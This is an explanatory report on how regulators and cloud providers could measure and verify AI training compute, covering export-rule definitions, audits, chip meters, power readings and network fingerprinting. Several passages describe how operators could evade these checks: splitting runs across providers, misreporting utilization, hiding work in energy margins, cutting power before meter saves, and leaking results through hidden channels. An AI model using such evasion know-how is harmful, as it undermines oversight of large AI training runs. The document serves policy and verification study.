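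Providers keep records by account, which is a login with a contract and a means of payment. A company may open dozens of accounts for different teams. If ten of those accounts each used 10^25 FLOP, a provider that checks accounts one at a time won't notice that the company used 10^26 FLOP in total.

Accounts in the same company's name are easy to add up. For other accounts, the provider has to look for signs of a common owner. Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect useful information, such as tax identifiers, bank details and login IP addresses, though customers can falsify much of it. For the largest customers, they suggest copying the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients. A bank may commission an intelligence report on a client's beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the client. Commissioning a report on every cloud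 customer would be too expensive, but few customers rent enough compute to need one, and most of those are large corporations.

Whose use to add together also depends on the rule. For a training threshold, the total would ideally cover everyone who contributes compute to the same model. A provider can't observe that, so the corporate group (a parent company and its subsidiaries) is a practical substitute. The group's total includes unrelated work if its subsidiaries train separate models, and it misses compute if two independent companies train a model together. Missing compute is the worse error because it can make the total lower than the training run itself, while including unrelated work only makes the total a looser upper bound on the run.

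Resellers complicate the count further because they rent machines from the company that operates them and rent them out again under their own name. If a reseller divides 5,000 H100s among 50 firms, the operator's invoices show one large customer instead of 50 small ones. If a developer rents 2,000 H100s directly from the operator and another 2,000 through the reseller, the operator will attribute only the first 2,000 to the developer. The reseller's records fill this gap. But if the operator and the reseller both report the developer's use of the same chips, a regulator will count it twice, so a rule has to specify which of them reports.

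### Ultimate parents and customers' customers

These definitions are difficult to apply in practice. For example, the November 2026 export rule's limit of 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) applies to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country.

Data centers have to check for "direct or indirect ownership or control", which Holland & Knight read as a broad view of who counts as a parent. For example, a Singapore company with no majority owner in China may still be covered if a Chinese firm holds 30% of it and appoints most of its board. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, adds that registering in a third country does not exempt a company from the rule, but that having a Chinese founder or minority shareholder is not enough on its own to bring a company under it.

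According to National Law Review (2026), BIS wants these checks to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A data center therefore has to keep checking a customer's status after signup. If a Chinese company buys a start-up that rents 800 H100s, the data center could go over the threshold on the day of the sale without renting out any more chips.

The rule also covers indirect access. According to its preamble, this includes customers from other countries that train models for a covered company, take part in such training, or provide models to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that data centers may need to know what their customers do for customers of their own, and may have to amend existing contracts to find out. AnJie Broad suggests asking who requested the training, who decides what the job involves, who receives the finished model,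 and whether anyone is subcontracting or reselling the compute.

Those answers could identify a training contract, but measuring the compute behind a shared service is harder. Suppose a French firm runs a chatbot on 1,000 H100s for thousands of businesses, including a Chinese retailer that receives 2% of the answers. The chips total 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold, and 2% of that is about 0.3 million. Each chip serves many businesses, so no particular chips belong to the retailer. The rule's phrase "providing SI models to a D:5 company" doesn't make clear which figure to use. (The rule calls AI "SI", for super intelligence, and D:5 is the list of embargoed countries.) With a count of operations, the firm could at least divide the total in proportion to the answers.

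### Linked data centers

A data center operator also has to decide which buildings to count toward the threshold, which applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) quotes the definition of linked facilities as those that use a network to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole".

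If a covered company rents 500 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand from the same operator, it has 7.9 million TPP at one site and 6.3 million at the other. The operator is over the threshold only if the sites are linked, which would bring the total to 14.2 million. AnJie Broad say that common ownership is not enough to link the sites, and that it depends on the network and on whether the operator can schedule work across both.

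The rule's definition joins its three conditions with "and", but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarizes them with "or". So a site that only stores backup copies of another site's data would be linked to that site under Katten's wording, but probably not under the rule's.

Neither wording includes a minimum network speed. Two sites can share ordinary web traffic over a connection far too slow for training one model on both at once, so the combined TPP may overstate the largest cluster a customer could use. Link speed matters much less for a cumulative total, because a developer can train at one site, save the weights and continue at another. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider whether to keep the compute for covered customers separate from the rest. That would make the count easier, but the operator would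 lose some of the flexibility of pooling its machines.

### Are separate covered customers added together?

After a data center operator identifies its covered customers and linked sites, it must still determine whether to add those customers' compute use together. For example, two subsidiaries of one Chinese company might rent 300 H100s each, while an unrelated Chinese company rents 200.

| Method of counting | Largest figure (million TPP) | License needed? |
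|---|---|---|
| Each company separately | 4.7 | No |
| Each corporate group | 9.5 | No |
| All covered companies together | 12.7 | Yes |

AnJie Broad and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer both think the rule leaves the question open, but Katten describes the threshold as compute provided to "a" covered company, which suggests that each company's compute is counted separately. BIS uses both the plural and the singular in its introduction to the rule, referring to compute for "companies" in the summary and for "an entity" a few pages later.

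If each company is counted separately, a data center could rent 750 H100s to each of 100 unrelated Chinese companies without needing a license under this provision, although together they would have almost 100 times the threshold. If they are all counted together, whether one company's 200 chips require a license depends on how many the others rent in the same data center, which that company cannot know. Separate counts make sense if the concern is that one company might train an advanced model, but a combined count makes more sense if BIS is worried about the total computing power available to China or expects that companies might pool what they rent.

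Neither method follows a customer from one operator to the next. A covered company with 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked data centers has 111 million TPP in total, but no more than 12 million at any one of them. Chips it rents inside the United States don't count at all because, as National Law Review explains, nobody has exported them.

### Developers with several providers

The largest developers now normally use several providers. In early 2024, Heim and colleagues cited OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google as examples of close ties between developers and providers. By 2026, Anthropic had compute deals with at least six suppliers. OpenAI signed large contracts with CoreWeave, Oracle and Amazon during 2025 while continuing to use Microsoft. These contracts show where the developers get their compute, but not whether they trained any one model on several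 suppliers' clusters.

Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at each of three providers, and the threshold for a training run is 10^26 FLOP. Each provider can correctly say that no run of that size took place entirely on its cluster. The developer's total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it could have done a run above the threshold, though the total doesn't prove that it did.

Errors in the providers' estimates also carry over into the sum. If all three providers had only billing records and assumed 35% utilization when the true figure was 29%, the real total would be 9.9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. Independent errors would partly cancel, but these would not because they come from the same assumption.

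Throughput records can reveal that a customer is training a model in stages at different providers, but their usefulness depends on the timing. The table compares two ways of dividing the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming H100s at 35% of their 16-bit peak.

| How the developer divides the year | Chips at each provider | Operations at each provider | Rate at each provider while in use |
|---|---|---|---|
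| One provider after another, four months each | 11,000 | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
| All three providers at once, all year | 3,700 | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s |

A rate of 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s is enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the developer uses the providers one after another, each provider sees a higher rate than that and has a reason to ask about the developer's plans. If the developer uses them all at once, each sees less than half of 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the rates are useful only when added together. With dated records, a regulator can add the rates for the same week and find that the developer's combined rate was 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

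### Would splitting a large run take more than ten providers?

Heim and colleagues compare dividing a run to "structuring" in finance, where criminals split a payment into parts too small for the bank to report. They think a provider can fairly easily detect a run divided among its own data centers, because it has all the records. For runs divided among several providers, they argue that a well-chosen threshold would itself deter customers.

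They observe that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last to be meaningfully better. If a regulator sets the threshold slightly above the largest existing models, a developer of the next generation would have to divide its run among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. Few providers have enough capacity, so a developer would struggle to find more than ten, let alone use them all without anyone noticing. If models keep growing, developers would need even more providers.

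If each provider reports only customers who exceed the threshold, the number of providers a customer needs to avoid being reported is the size of the run divided by the threshold, rounded up. For a run of 10^27 FLOP and a threshold of 10^26, that is ten. The number falls as the threshold is set further above the compute used to train current models. The 10^26 threshold was about 2.6 times the largest run with good published figures from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A run ten times as large as Llama's would have needed only four providers.

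The assumption of tenfold growth also fits some developers better than others. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so even a leading developer can release a new flagship model without a larger run. A developer that wants to go slightly over the threshold, say to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, needs only two providers. The argument is therefore strongest for runs far above the threshold and weak for runs near it. This weakness may matter more as better algorithms make smaller runs more capable.

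Whether large providers are still scarce depends on how fast the developer wants to finish. If the developer used ten providers in turn to complete a 10^27 FLOP run within a year, each would need about 92,000 H100s for five weeks, which few companies can offer. If it used all ten at the same time, each would need only about 9,200 H100s for the whole year, fewer than the 10,752 comparable chips on Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer. The market has also widened since the 2024 paper, which named nine of the largest cloud and data center companies. Three of Anthropic's suppliers (SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda) were not among them.

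Training at many sites at once is difficult because the chips have to keep exchanging updates. It is possible within one company. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several of its own data centers. Ten unrelated providers would have slower connections between them and perhaps different kinds of chip, and each could see large, regular transfers leaving its cluster. These difficulties are probably a bigger barrier to such a run than a shortage of providers.

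A developer can stay below the threshold with even fewer providers if each provider's count restarts every six months instead of every year. Five providers would then offer as much room over a year as ten with a yearly count. If providers don't connect accounts with the same owner, the developer may not need additional providers at all.

### Ways to obtain the sum

The developer already has all of its invoices, so a regulator could ask it for its total compute use and have each provider confirm its part. But a dishonest developer could leave out a provider, and the others would have no reason to object.

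Providers could record their large customers in a central register, listing each customer's ultimate parent and compute use. If every corporate group had one identification number in the register, providers would no longer have to match names and addresses themselves. But a register that providers could read would reveal a great deal about their competitors' business. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI all supply Anthropic with compute and also develop AI models, and each could look up how much Anthropic rented from the others. Heim and colleagues warn that exchanging such details may raise antitrust problems. Competitors that know one another's sales to each customer can more easily avoid competing on price. When the paper came out in 2024, American and British competition authorities were already examining ties between AI developers and cloud companies.

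**Reports to one regulator.** If each provider reports only to the regulator, its competitors learn nothing. The reporting level then has to be lower than the threshold for a training run, since three providers that report only above 10^26 FLOP would never mention the customer in the example. If a customer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP among at most ten providers, at least one must supply 10^25 or more, so a reporting level of 10^25 guarantees at least one report. The regulator can then ask the other providers about the same customer. The lower level also means more customers are reported, since 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million at 35% utilization and $2 per H100-hour, compared with $160 million for 10^26.

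A national regulator can usually demand reports only from providers in its jurisdiction. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report on a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the United States. They also expect that strict rules in one country would lead some customers and providers to move elsewhere.

Heim and colleagues also suggest a technical system that would let providers exchange information without exposing it. Additive secret sharing is one suitable method for adding up the providers' figures while keeping each one secret. Each provider splits its figure into random parts and gives one part to each of the other providers.

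Suppose providers A, B and C want to add their figures for one customer, in units of 10^25 FLOP. Each has a secret figure of 4. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum, so 104 becomes 4. Each provider picks two random numbers between 0 and 99, then chooses a third so that all three add up to 4. It keeps one of these numbers and sends one to each of the other two providers.

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Sum (last two digits) |
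|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 37 | 81 | 86 | 4 |
| B's figure | 62 | 19 | 23 | 4 |
| C's figure | 90 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Sum of parts (last two digits) | 89 | 8 | 15 | 12 |

Each provider adds the parts it holds and sends the result to the regulator. The regulator receives 89, 8 and 15, adds them to get 112, and keeps the last two digits. The total is therefore 12 units, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A never learns B's figure, because the only part it receives from B is a random number, 62. The regulator learns the total but not how the customer divided it among the providers. The method works as long as the true total is below 100 units, and the providers can choose a larger limit.

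B and C can work out A's figure from the parts they hold only if A also gives them the part it kept. But if the regulator published the total, B and C could together subtract their own figures from 12 to get A's. With only two providers, each could work out the other's figure without help. More elaborate methods reveal only whether the total is above 10^26. Providers that don't serve the customer should also take part and enter zero, because otherwise the list of participants would reveal the customer's suppliers.

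For a single country, ordinary reports to a regulator are simpler, and they show the regulator which provider to question. Secret sums are more useful where providers answer to different governments and no single authority has everyone's trust. Both methods require the providers to agree on who the customer is. If the developer in the example uses a different company name at each provider and nobody links the names, the regulator still gets three separate totals of 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

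## Checking the provider's figures and keeping customers' data confidential

A compute provider has a financial interest in the figures it reports. Its largest customers are the most likely to cross a threshold, and it loses revenue if a rule makes them leave or slow down. Some providers have also invested in the developers they serve, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon and Google have in Anthropic.

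Invoices offer some protection against misreported chip-hours, because a provider that bills for too few loses money and a customer billed for too many will complain. Nobody has a similar reason to correct the utilization, which doesn't appear on the invoice. If a customer rents 20,000 H100s for a year and runs them at 35% of their 16-bit peak, the chips perform 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the provider reported 15% instead, the estimate would fall to 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, just below a threshold of 10^26.

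### Developers that own their chips

When a developer trains on its own hardware, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B, there may be no invoice. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI, which is both a developer and a provider, was using the equivalent of 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025. A developer is the only company with detailed records of how the chips it owns and operates are used.

Such developers probably have good records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how AI companies divide their compute between training, experiments, internal use of their models and serving customers. It rates the feasibility as moderate to high, because companies are likely to monitor compute closely to control costs, and have to reserve hardware for large training runs months ahead. The main difficulty it identifies is sorting the compute into categories, which isn't necessary for calculating a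 total. An in-house developer could therefore probably produce a total as easily as a cloud provider, but a regulator would have more reason to want it checked.

In April 2026, Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on compute figures that companies reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to verify them.

### Audits of billing and allocation records

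An auditor can start with the provider's invoices and its log of which machines each customer had. Ansari judges that such records can be used now, although they cover only one provider at a time and leave out companies' own data centers.

The provider writes the records, so it could falsify them. Avellar and Grunewald, who proposed the half-yearly audits described earlier, accept that this is true of the documents behind most of their checks. An auditor can make falsification harder by comparing records that serve different purposes, such as invoices with customers' payments, or the allocation log with the network traffic from each node. To hide a customer, the provider would then have to change all of these records consistently.

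Sending the regulator a hash of each day's log would also make it harder for the provider to rewrite old records. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The regulator couldn't read the log from the hash, but an auditor could later use it to check whether the log had changed. The hash wouldn't show whether the log was accurate in the first place.

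The United States has no system for accrediting private auditors of chip exports. Avellar and Grunewald want one because BIS has too few resources to do the work itself. The administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but they don't expect even that to be enough. Private auditors could also have a conflict of interest if the provider chooses and pays them.

### Comparing the records with chips sold

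Sales records give an auditor a chip count that doesn't come from the provider. Suppose they show that a provider has 50,000 H100s, which amounts to 438 million chip-hours in a year, but the provider's reports account for only 350 million. The missing 88 million hours would be enough for 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilization. The chips may have been idle or under repair, but the auditor now knows how many hours the provider has to explain.

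This check requires knowing where the chips are, and sales records often don't show this. NVIDIA sells some chips directly to customers and others through server manufacturers and distributors, who may sell to many small resellers. BIS can see export filings, but these show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it still has. Only certain approved foreign data centers, called Data Center Validated End Users, have to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

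A chip register would record the current owner and location of every advanced AI chip. Ansari mentions one as part of a proposal for pausing AI development worldwide, but no general register exists. Malaysia may be moving toward something similar. Its trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

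Someone also has to check that the registered chips are physically present. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore need to test that the machines work, in addition to reading their labels.

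### Signed meters on chips

A meter built into each chip could count operations without relying on the operator's records. O'Gara and colleagues describe how such a meter could produce readings that an outsider can check:

1. The chip generates two linked numbers, a private key that never leaves the chip and a public key that goes into a register.
2. The meter adds up the chip's activity.
3. A protected part of the chip uses the private key to sign the reading.
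4. The regulator uses the public key to confirm that the reading came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since.

The signature proves where the reading came from, but it doesn't prove that the count is right, because the chip will sign a false number if someone tampers with the meter.

O'Gara and colleagues want a secure meter to be able to count arithmetic operations, instructions, tensor-core use, and data moved to memory and off the chip. Separate counts for each number format would also prevent 8-bit work from being mistaken for 16-bit work. Counting clock cycles is simpler and harder to tamper with, but it gives only an upper limit on operations, because a chip can run through cycles without performing any.

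Existing performance counters are unsuitable because users can reset them. A secure meter must keep its total even when the power is off. Permanent memory is too slow to update after every operation and wears out with frequent use, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total about once an hour. A small store of electrical charge would give the chip time to save once more if the power failed. Without that stored charge, an operator could cut the power just before each save and erase the record of up to 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per H100 each time.

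The regulator also needs readings from every chip. An operator with 10,000 chips could submit accurate readings from 9,000 of them and use the rest for a hidden training run. Meters therefore work best with a chip register and a way to verify which chips belong to a cluster.

Secure meters of this kind are still a proposal. In one design that Ansari reviews, the security circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, so space isn't the main obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. Ansari suggests adapting existing counters in the meantime, for domestic rules where providers cooperate.

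### How much compute power readings can rule out

An electricity meter outside the computers gives a reading that doesn't pass through the operator's chips or software. Data centers already measure their power use, and a very low reading can rule out a large cluster running at full speed. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared site by its heat. A more precise limit on the number of operations is much harder to get.

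Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much extra computation an operator could hide from an inspector who trusts the power meter. They assume that the declared work really ran, that the inspector can confirm its number format, and that the operator controls everything else.

The energy used per operation varies. In tests on an A100, matrix multiplication used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of that range came from the number format, but the values mattered too, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. With 16-bit numbers alone, energy use ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation.

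An operator can therefore do the declared work with values that use little energy and spend the savings on hidden work. Two limits apply, and the smaller one determines how much can stay hidden:

Energy limit = (declared operations × range in energy per operation + uncertainty in background energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Time limit = time left after the declared work × peak speed for the hidden work

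Suppose an A100's declared work uses 42% of its 16-bit peak, or 131 trillion operations per second. The range in energy used per operation leaves 143 watts unexplained, and uncertainty about the chip's background power adds 41 watts. Hidden 8-bit operations can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts is enough for about 360 trillion of them per second, and the chip has enough free time to run them. The inspector therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak.

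That is the worst case, and it may be impossible to reach because it combines the most favorable conditions for cheating. In an actual test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the chip's 16-bit capacity, nearly twice the amount they declared, while using the same energy as an honest run.

The inspector can lower the limit with more information or stronger assumptions. Each row of the table adds to the ones above it. The last column multiplies the result for one chip by 10,000 to give a sense of scale, but Kimpson and colleagues did not calculate a limit for a whole facility.

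| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden work as a multiple of 16-bit capacity | 10,000 A100s for a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Hidden work uses as much energy per operation as the language-model calculations tested | 0.071 | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| Chips were already in use, so their background power was in a narrower range | 0.059 | 5.8 × 10^24 |

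Only the last two rows would rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, and they depend on what the operator is trying to hide. Running the declared work again helps only if the inspector knows the chips' clock speed, and no method of checking that is ready for use. Without it, the limit stays at about 1. The energy readings in these tests came from the A100's own counter. A meter outside the building would also pick up cooling and losses in the power supply, which would loosen the limit.

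Kimpson had more success using electrical current to detect undeclared training, but that method identifies the kind of work, not the amount.

### Checking the data center's network link

An inspector can also monitor the data entering and leaving a data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device on every connection between the data center and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator kept the original data. Optical splitters would let the operator see exactly what the inspector received, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

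The inspector could later choose hashes at random and ask for the data they were computed from. A secure facility would run the declared work again and check whether the same inputs gave the same outputs. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The repeated run could also show how many operations the declared work needed.

To stop the results of undeclared work from leaving in hidden messages, the device would rewrite unused parts of the network data and adjust the timing of the traffic. If an operator could still smuggle out 1,000 bytes per second, extracting a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights would take more than four years, but extracting a few short answers from a hidden model would take much less time.

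The device wouldn't count operations, prevent hidden work inside the building or detect undeclared chips elsewhere. Someone would also have to make sure that no other connection left the site. So far the device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but checking the data also depends on repeating AI calculations exactly, which remains difficult.

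### What the records reveal about a customer

Monthly compute totals can reveal a customer's plans, though a single yearly total shows little about its models. If a customer's monthly use rises from 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP and stays there, a competitor might guess that a large training run has started and estimate when the new model could appear. The guess could be wrong, because the increase might come from experiments or more users.

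Detailed readings can reveal much more. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out a model's design and settings from a GPU's magnetic field or memory traffic. Other experiments did this using programs that ran on the same machine and read its power and energy counters. A provider that collects such data to improve its estimate of total compute may therefore also be collecting data that reveals its customers' trade secrets.

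The regulator doesn't need most of the data a provider collects. A provider that reads 10,000 chips every 30 seconds for a month collects 864 million readings, but it can send the regulator one total. It can disclose even less by reporting only customers above a compute threshold, or by giving a range, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, instead of the exact figure.

**Keeping data for less time.** The provider can delete detailed readings once it has calculated the total, which limits what could later be stolen or obtained by court order. But then an auditor can't check the calculation. With half-yearly audits, the provider would need to keep at least a sample of the readings for six months or more. Hashes don't solve this, because an auditor can check them only against the original data. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the operator would have to store its traffic for as long as it wanted to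 be able to prove compliance.

Confidential computing could let the regulator trust a total without seeing the readings behind it. A protected area of the chip would read the counters, calculate the total and sign it. However, O'Gara and colleagues warn that existing protected areas have security flaws, and that giving them access to more of the chip increases the risk of leaks. Combining readings from thousands of chips this way also needs more research. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a separate processor outside the AI chip might do this work without slowing the chip down.

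### Objections over cost, competition and surveillance

Providers would have to pay for staff, storage and audits, and some security features could interrupt their work. O'Gara and colleagues note that cases that disable a chip when opened could cause frequent stoppages in a cluster of thousands of chips, even if each case rarely gave a false alarm. The usual reply to these concerns is to check only the largest customers and start with records that providers already keep. This reply is good for billing audits but weaker for new hardware, which adds to the cost of every chip that contains it.

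Companies also worry about losing trade secrets to competitors. O'Gara and colleagues add that leaks could make AI development more of a race, because a developer that learned of a rival's progress might speed up and spend less time on safety. But they also argue that reliable checks could benefit chipmakers. If the American government could verify how foreign customers used the chips, it might have less reason to extend its sales restrictions to more countries.

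The surveillance objection has a precedent in the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s and which would have let authorized government agencies listen to encrypted calls. Privacy concerns and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. A compute meter would report the amount of compute used, not the content of anyone's work, but it could become more intrusive if a government later required more detailed readings or used the meter to shut down chips.

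O'Gara and colleagues propose several safeguards in response. They would monitor only high-end AI chips in data centers, which made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023. They also suggest publishing the meter's design, telling owners what data it shares, setting legal limits on officials' access, and reviewing the rules at least once a year. The limit to high-end chips may not last, because governments will face pressure to monitor far more computers if people can eventually train dangerous models on ordinary ones.

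Cloud companies often don't know what their customers run, and may not want to find out. They wouldn't need to know under a rule based only on total compute, but the November 2026 export rule also depends on who is using the chips. According to Jones Day, a supplier "knows" about a prohibited use if it is aware of a high probability of one. According to the National Law Review, BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the checks that data centers run on their own customers.
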